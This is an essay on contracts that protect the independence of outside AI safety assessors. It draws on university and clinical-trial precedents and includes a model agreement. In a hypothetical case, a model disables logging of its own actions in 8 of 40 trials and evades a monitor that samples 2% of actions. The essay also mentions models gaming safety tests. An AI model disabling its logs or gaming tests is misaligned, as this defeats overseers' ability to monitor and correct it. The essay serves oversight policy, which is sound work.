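Next, the developer asks to change "a serious weakness" to "a notable weakness". The assessor should refuse, because the change protects no secret and no user, and the developer would probably not ask to change "excellent" to "adequate". The developer might fairly object that "serious" is vague, and the assessor could then define it or use a published scale. Anthropic has drafted one for jailbreaks that help with hacking, based on how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use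 and find. But a jailbreak scores lower if a trusted person keeps it secret, so the score reflects the present danger as well as how bad the weakness is.

Finally, the draft says that the developer's monitor missed 9 of 40 attacks and a rival's missed 2. Both companies have cleared their figures for publication, but the developer wants the comparison removed. It would probably have welcomed the comparison if it had done better, which suggests that its motive is embarrassment, and that doesn't justify removal. It could still object that the tests were unequal. OpenAI recommends that controlled comparisons use the same tasks, scoring and budget. If the rival's monitor faced easier attacks, the assessor should explain the difference or drop the comparison.

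### When the secret is the evidence

A request can pass this test even when it would remove the information readers most need. Suppose an assessor concludes that a developer's safeguards will be inadequate within six months because the company plans to train its next model with ten times as much computing power. The plan is a genuine trade secret, but without it readers have to trust the assessor's forecast without seeing the reason for it.

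Anthropic says evaluators should see information that it can't publish, and should share "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. This protects the public only if the developer can't use the secrecy of the evidence as a reason to remove a conclusion. OpenAI had that power over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR said OpenAI didn't use it. If a forecast would give away a confidential plan, the assessor could write "within a year" instead of "within six months", which is less precise but still warns the public.

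The assessor can also describe the evidence in general terms, for example as "the company's plans for its next model". It could show the full evidence to another qualified group, such as a government institute, which would check the reasoning and publish whether it agreed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several evaluators and encourage them to explain how their conclusions differ. If two groups saw the same evidence and disagreed about the risk, readers would know not to rely too heavily on either.

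A second opinion on redactions matters most when the research reaches an unfavorable conclusion. A developer usually benefits from showing strong evidence that its model is safe, so it has a reason to redact little of it. Redacting evidence that supports a warning protects confidential information but also makes the warning easier to dismiss.

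## How do university contracts protect the freedom to publish?

Universities were accepting companies' money long before AI assessors were accepting special access, and they have a standard way to handle a sponsor's secrets. A freedom-to-publish clause guarantees researchers the right to publish, usually after a limited delay. The sponsor sees the text first, can have its own confidential information removed, and can ask for a short delay to file patents, but it can't forbid publication.

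### The standard bargain

The UK government's *Model agreements for collaborative research* recommends starting negotiations from the Lambert toolkit, a set of model contracts written by British universities, companies and professional bodies. Under one of these contracts, *Model Collaboration Agreement 1* (2018), the university owns the results and must send the sponsor details of any planned publication before submitting it. The parties choose a notice period of 30, 60 or 90 days when they sign. The sponsor then has 15 or 30 days to object in writing.

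The company can object to publication for only two reasons. If it reasonably believes it needs time to seek a patent or similar protection, it can delay publication for up to the maximum period set in the contract. It can also block publication of its own confidential "Background", which means the information, data, software and materials it brought to the project.

Suppose the parties agree on 60 days' notice, 30 days to object and a maximum delay of three months. The university sends a draft on March 1. If the sponsor hasn't objected by March 31, the researchers can submit the paper on April 30, although an optional sentence still protects confidential Background. If the sponsor asks for the full delay on March 31, they can submit it on June 30. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts require written approval, so researchers can't publish if they get no reply.

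The template also lets the sponsor remove confidential information it brought to the project (Background) from a publication, but not the project's results. If an AI assessor worked under the Lambert terms, the developer could remove the figure for the share of actions its monitor checks, which would be confidential Background. It couldn't remove the assessor's finding that the monitor had missed nine attacks, because that would be a result.

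The University of California's *Academic Policy* instead lists terms its campuses should refuse. Normally, it states, "a contract or grant is unacceptable if it limits" the freedom to publish. Examples include terms that give the sponsor ownership of the results or the final decision on what to publish, or that allow an "unreasonably long" delay. One exception lets a sponsor reserve the right to publish first if that right passes to the university after a reasonable time. Government agencies, as well as companies, can restrict publication. In 1970 the university's president restated the policy after the US Department of the Interior refused to let the university release a study.

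### Why universities refuse vetoes

The Lambert contract bases the right to publish on the university's "primary charitable purpose" of advancing education. This right overrides everything else in the agreement and covers students as well as staff. The University of California notes that research projects often form the basis of dissertations and theses, so a sponsor that could block publication might also stop a student from finishing a degree.

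American universities also have a legal reason to protect the freedom to publish. US export controls restrict who may receive certain technology, and sharing it with a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export. Fundamental research is exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

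A sponsor may review a paper without ending the exemption, but only to check that it doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied, or to protect patent rights, in which case any delay must be temporary. According to the University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information*, research loses the exemption if the sponsor will also consider whether to withhold the results. A contract checklist from Louisiana Tech University (2019) tells staff that sponsor review is acceptable but sponsor approval is not. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* warns that even a general requirement to hold a paper "pending review" would disqualify a project.

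These rules therefore allow a narrow right to redact but not a right to approve publication. They also give a university's negotiators a practical argument against a veto, which could force the university to check the nationality of everyone in the laboratory. The University of California forbids its employees to accept such restrictions even in a spoken side agreement. But the argument applies only to research that involves technology the government controls, and much medical research doesn't. The exemption also returns once the restrictions on publication expire.

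The regulation doesn't limit the exemption to universities, so a nonprofit AI assessor could make the same argument. However, the exemption covers the results of the research, not controlled technology that a company provides for it. If a developer gave an assessor controlled details of an unreleased model, the export rules would still apply to those details, even if the assessor were free to publish its results.

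### What medical schools agreed to

Drug trials are the best place to compare these principles with practice, because researchers have surveyed medical schools and read trial documents. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002) describes a survey in which Kevin Schulman and colleagues asked 108 US medical schools how many of their contracts met standards that medical journal editors had just issued.

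At the median school, only 1% of contracts guaranteed that a multi-hospital trial's authors could see all of its data, while the top quarter of schools scored above 21%, according to an abstract posted by Stanford Health Care. Schools usually secured access to the data from their own patients. But Robert Califf, a co-author, pointed out that one hospital's share of a trial is almost never large enough to give a statistically significant result. A researcher could therefore be free to publish but lack the data needed for a result worth publishing.

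At the median school, less than 1% of contracts guaranteed publication. Schulman said institutions felt "almost powerless in these contracts", according to KFF Health News' *Researchers Say They Have Little Input in Studies Sponsored by Drug Companies*.

In 2004, Mello, Clarridge and Studdert asked schools which contract clauses they would accept. About 85% of the 107 that took part said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish results. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) summarizes that survey, but examines what trial protocols allowed rather than what schools said they would accept. A protocol is the detailed plan that researchers submit to an ethics committee before a trial.

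Kasenda and colleagues read 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company the right to disapprove or at least review publications.

That figure doesn't show that schools were breaking their own rules. The two studies mostly covered different countries. Kasenda and colleagues also combined vetoes with ordinary review rights because the wording was often too vague to separate them, so many of the 393 agreements may have allowed no more than the Lambert template does.

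Danish researchers have studied publication rights in clinical trials from three periods. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues), a Danish version of a paper from 2006, examined protocols from 1994–95 and 2004. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain the documents of 42 trials approved in 2012 and 2013.

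| Count | Protocols | Sponsor had some right over publication | Strongest rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues, 1994–95 | 44 | 40 (91%) | In 22, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript |
| Kasenda and colleagues, 2000–03 | 456 that mentioned an agreement | 393 (86%) | Not counted separately |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues, 2004 | 44 | 41 (93%) | Similar to 1994–95 |
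| Paludan-Müller and colleagues, 2012–13 | 32 fully sponsored by industry | 29 (91%) | In 13 of all 42 trials, researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments |

A sponsor's right to comment is close to a veto if researchers must comply with the comments. Paludan-Müller and colleagues also found that the sponsor could stop 23 of the 42 trials for any reason. None of the consent documents told patients about limits on publication. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements themselves to see the protocols, so they couldn't publish detailed examples of the clauses.

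Some trial protocols still give the sponsor a veto over publication. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham* (Deer, Nunley and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a treatment for back pain. The protocol bars anyone from publishing the results "without the prior written consent of the sponsor", the treatment's manufacturer. The authors work mostly at private clinics, but the trial's sites include academic centers. Each site's contract governs its publication rights, so an academic center may have negotiated better terms. Other protocols rule out an arbitrary veto. In the *PrImary decompressive Craniectomy in AneurySmal Subarachnoid hemOrrhage (PICASSO) trial*, the parties must agree before anyone publishes, but nobody may refuse without good reason.

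### Did sponsors use these rights?

In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018) surveyed lead academic authors on recent trials fully funded by industry. Of the 80 who replied, 4% reported a delay in publication and 11% reported disagreements with the funder, according to Physician's Weekly (2018). Most had found the collaboration beneficial.

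This suggests that open conflict is uncommon, but Rasmussen and colleagues found these authors through their published papers, so the sample would not include a researcher whose funder had blocked publication altogether. The funder also helped analyze the data in 73% of the trials and report the results of 87%, and a company that helps write a paper has less need to object to it afterwards.

### Reforms after the scandals

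In the fall of 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors issued the standards that Schulman used. Under these standards, authors should have access to all of a trial's data, they or an independent committee should control what is published, and investigators should take full part in designing the trial. More than 500 journals used the committee's guidelines. The editors had some leverage because companies want the prestige of publishing in a leading journal. Kasenda and colleagues quote a later version, in which the editors advise authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their ability to publish "independently when and where they choose".

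Schulman's figures are better read as a baseline, because his survey began within about two months of the new standards' release. California Healthline's *Most Research Contracts Fail To Follow Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines, NEJM Study Finds* (2002) was therefore premature in reporting that contracts had "largely" ignored the standards. The later Danish counts are more discouraging, because the share of industry trials with some constraint was about the same in 2012–13 as in 1994–95. The samples are small, though, and the constraints could have become milder without changing that share.

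Editors can refuse papers that a sponsor controlled, but they can't do anything about papers that are never submitted. They also depend on what authors tell them. Kasenda and colleagues compared 25 articles that implied the authors had been free to publish with the trial protocols. In 18 cases, the protocol gave the company rights over publication. Among all 268 published trials whose agreements they could check, 74% of the articles didn't mention the agreement.

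In 2001, after the Olivieri affair, the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals adopted a policy against contract clauses that would stop researchers from telling patients about risks. Such a rule means that a researcher doesn't have to fight the company alone, as long as the university checks contracts. UCSF didn't require that check before Betty Dong signed hers. None of the counts above drew on Toronto's own ethics committees, so they can't show whether its policy worked.

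The evidence for trial registration is better. Registration lets outsiders notice a missing result, though it doesn't give researchers any right to publish. Journals reported failed antidepressant trials more honestly after registration became common. Registers also have gaps. Paludan-Müller and colleagues couldn't find 794 of the 1,401 trials on the Danish ethics committees' website in any register, though some were probably registered under details that the website didn't give.

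### When the sponsor holds the model

The protection in university contracts depends on researchers still having something to publish after the sponsor leaves. An optional clause in the Lambert template lets the sponsor end a project on three months' notice. The right to publish survives, and the sponsor must cover certain costs, including staff it had agreed to fund. But the university loses its license to use the sponsor's Background, which includes the software and data the sponsor provided for the project. A hospital would still have its patients' records if a sponsor left, but an AI assessor would lose the model and couldn't repeat a test that a reviewer questioned or check whether the developer had fixed a problem. It might also lose its transcripts if they were on the developer's computers.

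The usual notice periods also suit drug trials better than AI. Ninety days is a small part of a trial that lasts years, but an AI developer may replace its model in that time. METR gave the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report only a week with the draft, so its notice terms were already better than the template's.

The template's right to publish covers papers in journals or electronic repositories and talks at conferences or seminars. It doesn't clearly cover public warnings or reports on an assessor's own website, where METR publishes. The contract allows disclosures that a law or regulator requires, but an assessor that wanted to warn a government agency on its own initiative might need the developer's permission.

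A small nonprofit would also find these terms harder to obtain and enforce. According to the abstract posted by Stanford Health Care, the median medical school in Schulman's survey signed 103 trial agreements a year, so it could risk losing a sponsor over one clause. An assessor has far fewer developers to choose from. It can't cite a university-wide policy that its staff have no power to waive, and it may have to hire outside lawyers, as METR did for the Frontier Risk Report.

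If a dispute starts, the Lambert template gives the parties 14 days to settle it, then gives their senior officers another 14. After that, either side can go to court in England. A company that wants to protect its confidential information doesn't have to wait, and it can sue in any country. A university can afford to defend such a case, though UCSF refused to defend Dong. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff might withdraw its report just to avoid the legal costs.

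## Which contract terms would keep access research independent?

University contracts usually let a sponsor remove its own secrets from a paper but not block publication of the results. Several organizations have proposed similar rules for AI assessors. They largely agree that the assessor should decide what to conclude, but they differ on how much evidence the public should see and who should pay.

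### Where the proposals agree and differ

Brundage and colleagues think companies should have a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. METR had a similar arrangement for its autumn study of Anthropic. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic could redact facts but could not veto METR's conclusions.

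FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also does paid work for AI developers, sets out its publication rules in *We are committed to transparency*. It keeps the right to publish insights that don't disclose confidential information, and has turned down contracts that would restrict that right. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for example until a developer has patched a flaw, but not to protect a company's competitive position. NDAs weaken this policy a good deal, and FAR.AI acknowledges that it often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models.

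Assessors also keep some of their own work secret. Apollo Research starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it. Canada's AI safety institute instead recommends openness by default.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* about relying on verdicts whose basis is hidden. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a company's tests because training taught it to game them. A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because accountants mostly agree on how to reach one. AI assessors don't yet agree on their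 methods, so other experts need to see their evidence.

Brundage and colleagues partly address this with four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. The second requires more private information and less trust in the company's statements, and is the near-term goal for leading developers. The top two aren't yet feasible, but at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. If a report stated its level, readers would be less likely to mistake "we found no evidence of sabotage" for proof that there was none.

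The proposals differ most on taking money from AI companies. METR takes none, and Apollo charges them a market rate. FAR.AI also charges them, but caps this income at 10% of its revenue and promises to disclose the share.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

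A shared fund that chose the assessors would keep developers from picking the most lenient one, but only if developers had to accept its choices. Otherwise a company could pay its share and still refuse access.

### A model agreement: before the work starts

The clauses below combine these proposals with lessons from earlier disputes. The time limits are illustrative, and a real contract would need fuller definitions.

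> On the day work starts, the parties will publish their names, the subject and the expected date of the report. If the work ends without a report, they will publish that too.

Public registration prevents either side from quietly abandoning a study and lets readers notice when a report is missing. It also makes it harder for the developer to keep its plans secret, since rivals might guess that a new model is coming. The entry could therefore say "safeguards against misuse" and leave out the model's name until the model is released.

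> Either party may publish this agreement.

Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Without a clause allowing it to disclose those terms, an assessor might have to hide the fact that its report needed approval. The drawback of disclosure for the developer is that the next assessor will know what the developer conceded to the last one and ask for the same.

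> The developer will provide access, computing and equipment but no payment. Nobody who holds shares in the developer or worked there in the past year may work on the assessment. The developer will not hire anyone from the assessment team for a year after publication.

A conflict-of-interest term protects against authors who hope for a fee, a rising share price or a job. Anthropic already accepts part of this, saying that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and assessors in either direction. These would keep developers from hiring some people in a small field, and assessors from hiring former insiders who would know where to look. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time. Apollo's rule of taking such people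 off the affected evaluation seems more practical than refusing to employ them.

### What the developer may change

> The assessor decides what to conclude and how to word it, even when a conclusion rests on confidential evidence. The developer may suggest changes.

This term bars the developer from vetoing publication or forcing researchers to soften what they write. Under METR's agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have blocked a warning based on non-public information. The second half of the term's first sentence would have prevented that. The developer must tolerate criticism it considers unfair, but it can publish a reply.

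> The developer may remove only trade secrets, personal data, details that would help someone cause serious harm, and facts that a named law requires it to withhold. It may also delay publication of a security flaw for up to 45 days while it fixes the flaw. The assessor's test results are not trade secrets.

A closed list of what counts as confidential prevents a developer from treating everything it hasn't published as confidential. The developer couldn't hide that a team had skipped a safety test, for example. This is also the drawback for developers, because companies often have information that is embarrassing but not secret in any useful sense.

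The list would not have allowed METR to publish much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the November report, because many of those facts are probably real trade secrets. An assessor that wanted to publish more would have to negotiate over particular facts or ask the developer to set a date for releasing them.

> The developer has 14 days after receiving the draft to request removals, with a reason for each. If it requests none, the assessor may publish.

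The deadline stops a developer from delaying a report by not answering. The developer needs lawyers and engineers who can review a report quickly, and if they miss the deadline, a genuine secret could be published. The assessor could reduce that risk by sending a reminder two days before the deadline.

> The report will mark each removal and give the reason. The assessor will state whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions, and the developer may not edit that statement.

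METR already had most of this in its autumn study. Requiring every removal to be marked would also cover the minor cuts that METR made without notice in its Frontier Risk Report. Marks can make a report look as if the developer is hiding something, and they sometimes reveal part of a secret. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing the removed content. In such cases the statement may have to be vague about the content, but it can still indicate how much the removal matters.

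### When the parties disagree

> If the parties disagree about a removal, an expert whom both have named in advance will read the passage in confidence and decide within ten days.

Unless a neutral expert decides what counts as a developer's secret, the developer makes the final decision, as OpenAI seems to under its November protocols. Using an expert requires the developer to trust one more outsider with its secrets and pay part of the expert's fee.

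> Nothing in this agreement limits what the assessor may say on the basis of public information.

A clause protecting the assessor's freedom to comment on public models prevents a developer from using an access agreement to silence an expert about its other products. FAR.AI says it will never sign an agreement that would jeopardize this freedom. The developer gives up very little, since the assessor could have made the same criticism without special access. The parties might still argue about whether a comment drew on confidential knowledge, so the assessor should keep a record of its public sources.

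> The developer may end access early only for a security breach, a serious breach of this agreement or a legal requirement, and must publish the reason. The assessor keeps its results and may still report them.

The drug company Apotex ended Nancy Olivieri's trials when she wanted to warn patients, and her contracts allowed the company to do so. A clause barring an AI developer from ending access early would let an assessor finish its work after finding something unwelcome. The developer might then have to keep an old model running or host someone it no longer trusts, so the agreement should have a fixed end date.

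> The assessor may report a serious danger to a regulator or government safety institute at any time, in confidence, without the developer's permission.

A contract should let an assessor warn officials before its report clears review if it finds, for example, that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would then run the risk that officials leak its secrets or open an investigation. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report attempts to interfere with their work, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

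### One finding, from day 0 to publication

Suppose an assessor agrees to study how well a developer monitors its own AI agents. On day 0, a public register lists both parties, the subject of the study and a planned report date of day 60.

On day 28 the assessor finds that the model turned off logging of its own actions in 9 of 40 trials. The company's monitor, which checks one action in fifty, missed all nine. The assessor tells the developer the same day, who then has until day 73 to fix the flaw before the assessor can publish the finding. The assessor could also warn a government institute, but the model has few permissions and the danger isn't urgent.

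The developer receives the draft on day 40 and replies on day 52, two days before its deadline. It points out that a server fault stopped the log in one trial. The assessor checks the transcript, agrees and changes the figure from nine to eight. The developer also wants to delay the finding until day 73, which the agreement allows. Finally, it wants to delete "which checks one action in fifty", saying this detail would help someone evade the monitor.

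The assessor objects to the deletion because the figure changes what the finding means. If the monitor checks 2% of actions at random and each trial involved one relevant action, the chance that it checked none of the eight is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so it probably never saw them. Readers told only that the monitor "missed all eight" might think it had examined them and noticed nothing wrong, which would call for a better monitor rather than for checking more actions.

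The parties send the passage to their neutral expert on day 54. The expert decides on day 62 that the developer may remove the exact figure but not the explanation. On day 70 the developer tells the assessor that it now gets an alert whenever an agent's log stops. The assessor has no time to test this, so it attributes the claim to the company. On day 73 it publishes:

> The model turned off logging of its own actions in 8 of 40 trials. The company's monitor missed all eight, probably because it checks only a small share of actions (exact share removed for security). The company says it has since added an alert for stopped logs, but we have not tested it.

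The assessor adds that it relied on the missing figure to explain the failure, and that an outside expert approved removing it. The report also names the monitor's version, because Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the conditions they depend on change.

Each side got something it had a fair claim to. The developer corrected an error, protected a detail and had 45 days to work on a fix, but it couldn't delay publication of the finding beyond that. If the developer hadn't replied by its deadline, the assessor could have published the original draft on day 55, including the mistake about the ninth trial.

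The agreement still has a weakness. If the developer had released the model on day 50, its first customers would have known from the register that someone was studying the monitoring, but not what the study had found.

### Would developers agree to this?

Developers have already accepted some of these terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave up the right to approve METR's Frontier Risk Report. But Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by new partners, and none of the agreements described so far sends disputes to anyone outside the developer.

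A developer might also sign such a contract and then share less. This is the most serious objection, because Anthropic's openness with METR in the autumn probably depended on its power to keep the evidence private. If a neutral expert could have overruled Anthropic, the company might have withheld its most sensitive data, and METR would have had less evidence for its conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of the assessor's team, on the company's premises and under a stricter NDA. They also suggest having an AI model summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly. Someone would need to check the summaries against the originals, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did with some of theirs.

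An assessor that can't get every clause should probably insist on public registration, control of its conclusions and the right to say whether removals mattered. Accepting these terms would reveal almost no trade secrets, so a developer that refuses them needs a reason other than secrecy. The assessor could give up the neutral expert if the alternative were no access.

Developers also have reason to worry about leaks. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

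A right to approve reports would not have prevented either incident. Security measures are a better response, and a contract can require them. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, keeps a log of slips and has outside experts test its security at least once a year. In October, Anthropic went further by supplying METR's team with company equipment and a place to work. A developer could also insist on a right to suspend access after a breach, which the clause on ending access allows.

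Formal terms can also slow the work, which is a fair concern now that assessments follow one another so quickly. METR's *Updates* lists four publications on Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems between September 22 and November 5, 2026. Negotiating a new contract for each would waste weeks. The parties could sign one standing agreement and add a page for each study with its subject, access and dates. They would also choose the neutral expert once, before any dispute.

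Much of the delay and effort comes from providing the access itself. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's statement that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support". A commenter who appeared to have been involved said Anthropic was overhauling its systems then, which made it hard to keep a model running for METR. Both organizations also kept changing their points of contact, and a looser contract would not have solved any of these problems.

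### What could give assessors more bargaining power?

Common standards would help assessors refuse bad terms, because a small assessor that won't accept a veto is harder to replace when its competitors have all adopted the same rule. The AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, at its launch, as Transluce's invitation to the event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, had announced. Governments have also begun to write guidance, including the best-practice document for third-party evaluators that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July 2026.

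This matters more as the number of assessors grows. By October Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. More assessors can examine more risks, but they also give a developer more choice. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also propose an oversight body modeled on the one that supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The new body could withdraw accreditation from auditors that didn't meet its standards.

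Large customers could demand reports written under such terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for fields like health and defense. A health ministry could reject any report that the developer had the right to veto. The developer would then lose sales by insisting on a veto, so the assessor wouldn't have to negotiate for independence without support.

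Insurance has been tied to safety inspection before. According to Koivula and Tlaie, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, and more than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection organizations, which now test cars and medical devices. An insurer could charge an AI developer less if a credible assessor had examined the developer's safeguards, but a report that omitted unfavorable findings would be of little use to the insurer.

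AI risks are harder to insure than boiler risks because a boiler failure usually damages one building, while a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many countries at once. Koivula and Tlaie want clear liability laws because a developer that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to buy insurance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require leading AI companies, in their contracts, to have insurance covering AI risks.

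The law can also directly create demand for outside evaluation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed in July, that from January 2028 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies that sign it to give qualified outside evaluators enough access, information and time. The access should also be free, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

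These rules make it harder for developers to go without assessors, but a developer that commissions its own audit can still look for an accommodating auditor, and a summary can leave out a lot. A law would better protect auditors' independence if it also gave them control of the published text. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal safe harbors for good-faith auditing, which would help a nonprofit that can't afford to fight a lawsuit.

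### What a contract can't fix

An assessor can't request a record it has never heard of, as the academics who worked with Meta in 2020 found. A contract could help by requiring the developer to list its relevant data and announce any product changes during a study. But the developer would still decide what was relevant, and its own staff might not know that an old log contained what the assessor needed.

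A contract also cannot guarantee that an evaluator is skilled. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An evaluator with an employee's access and complete freedom to publish could still run a weak test and report no problems.

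Friendships are harder to regulate than shares or fees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers take these ties into account, whereas excluding everyone with friends at a leading AI company might make it hard for an assessor to find qualified staff.

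Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The clause on ending access would protect a study in progress, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to invite the assessor back. The commenter on LessWrong proposed that whenever at least ten people at an AI company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. This rule could reduce METR's dependence on the developer, because METR wouldn't need a new invitation for each model. But a company that had promised this voluntarily could withdraw the promise after a bad report, and if the rule named only METR, every other assessor would still need an invitation.
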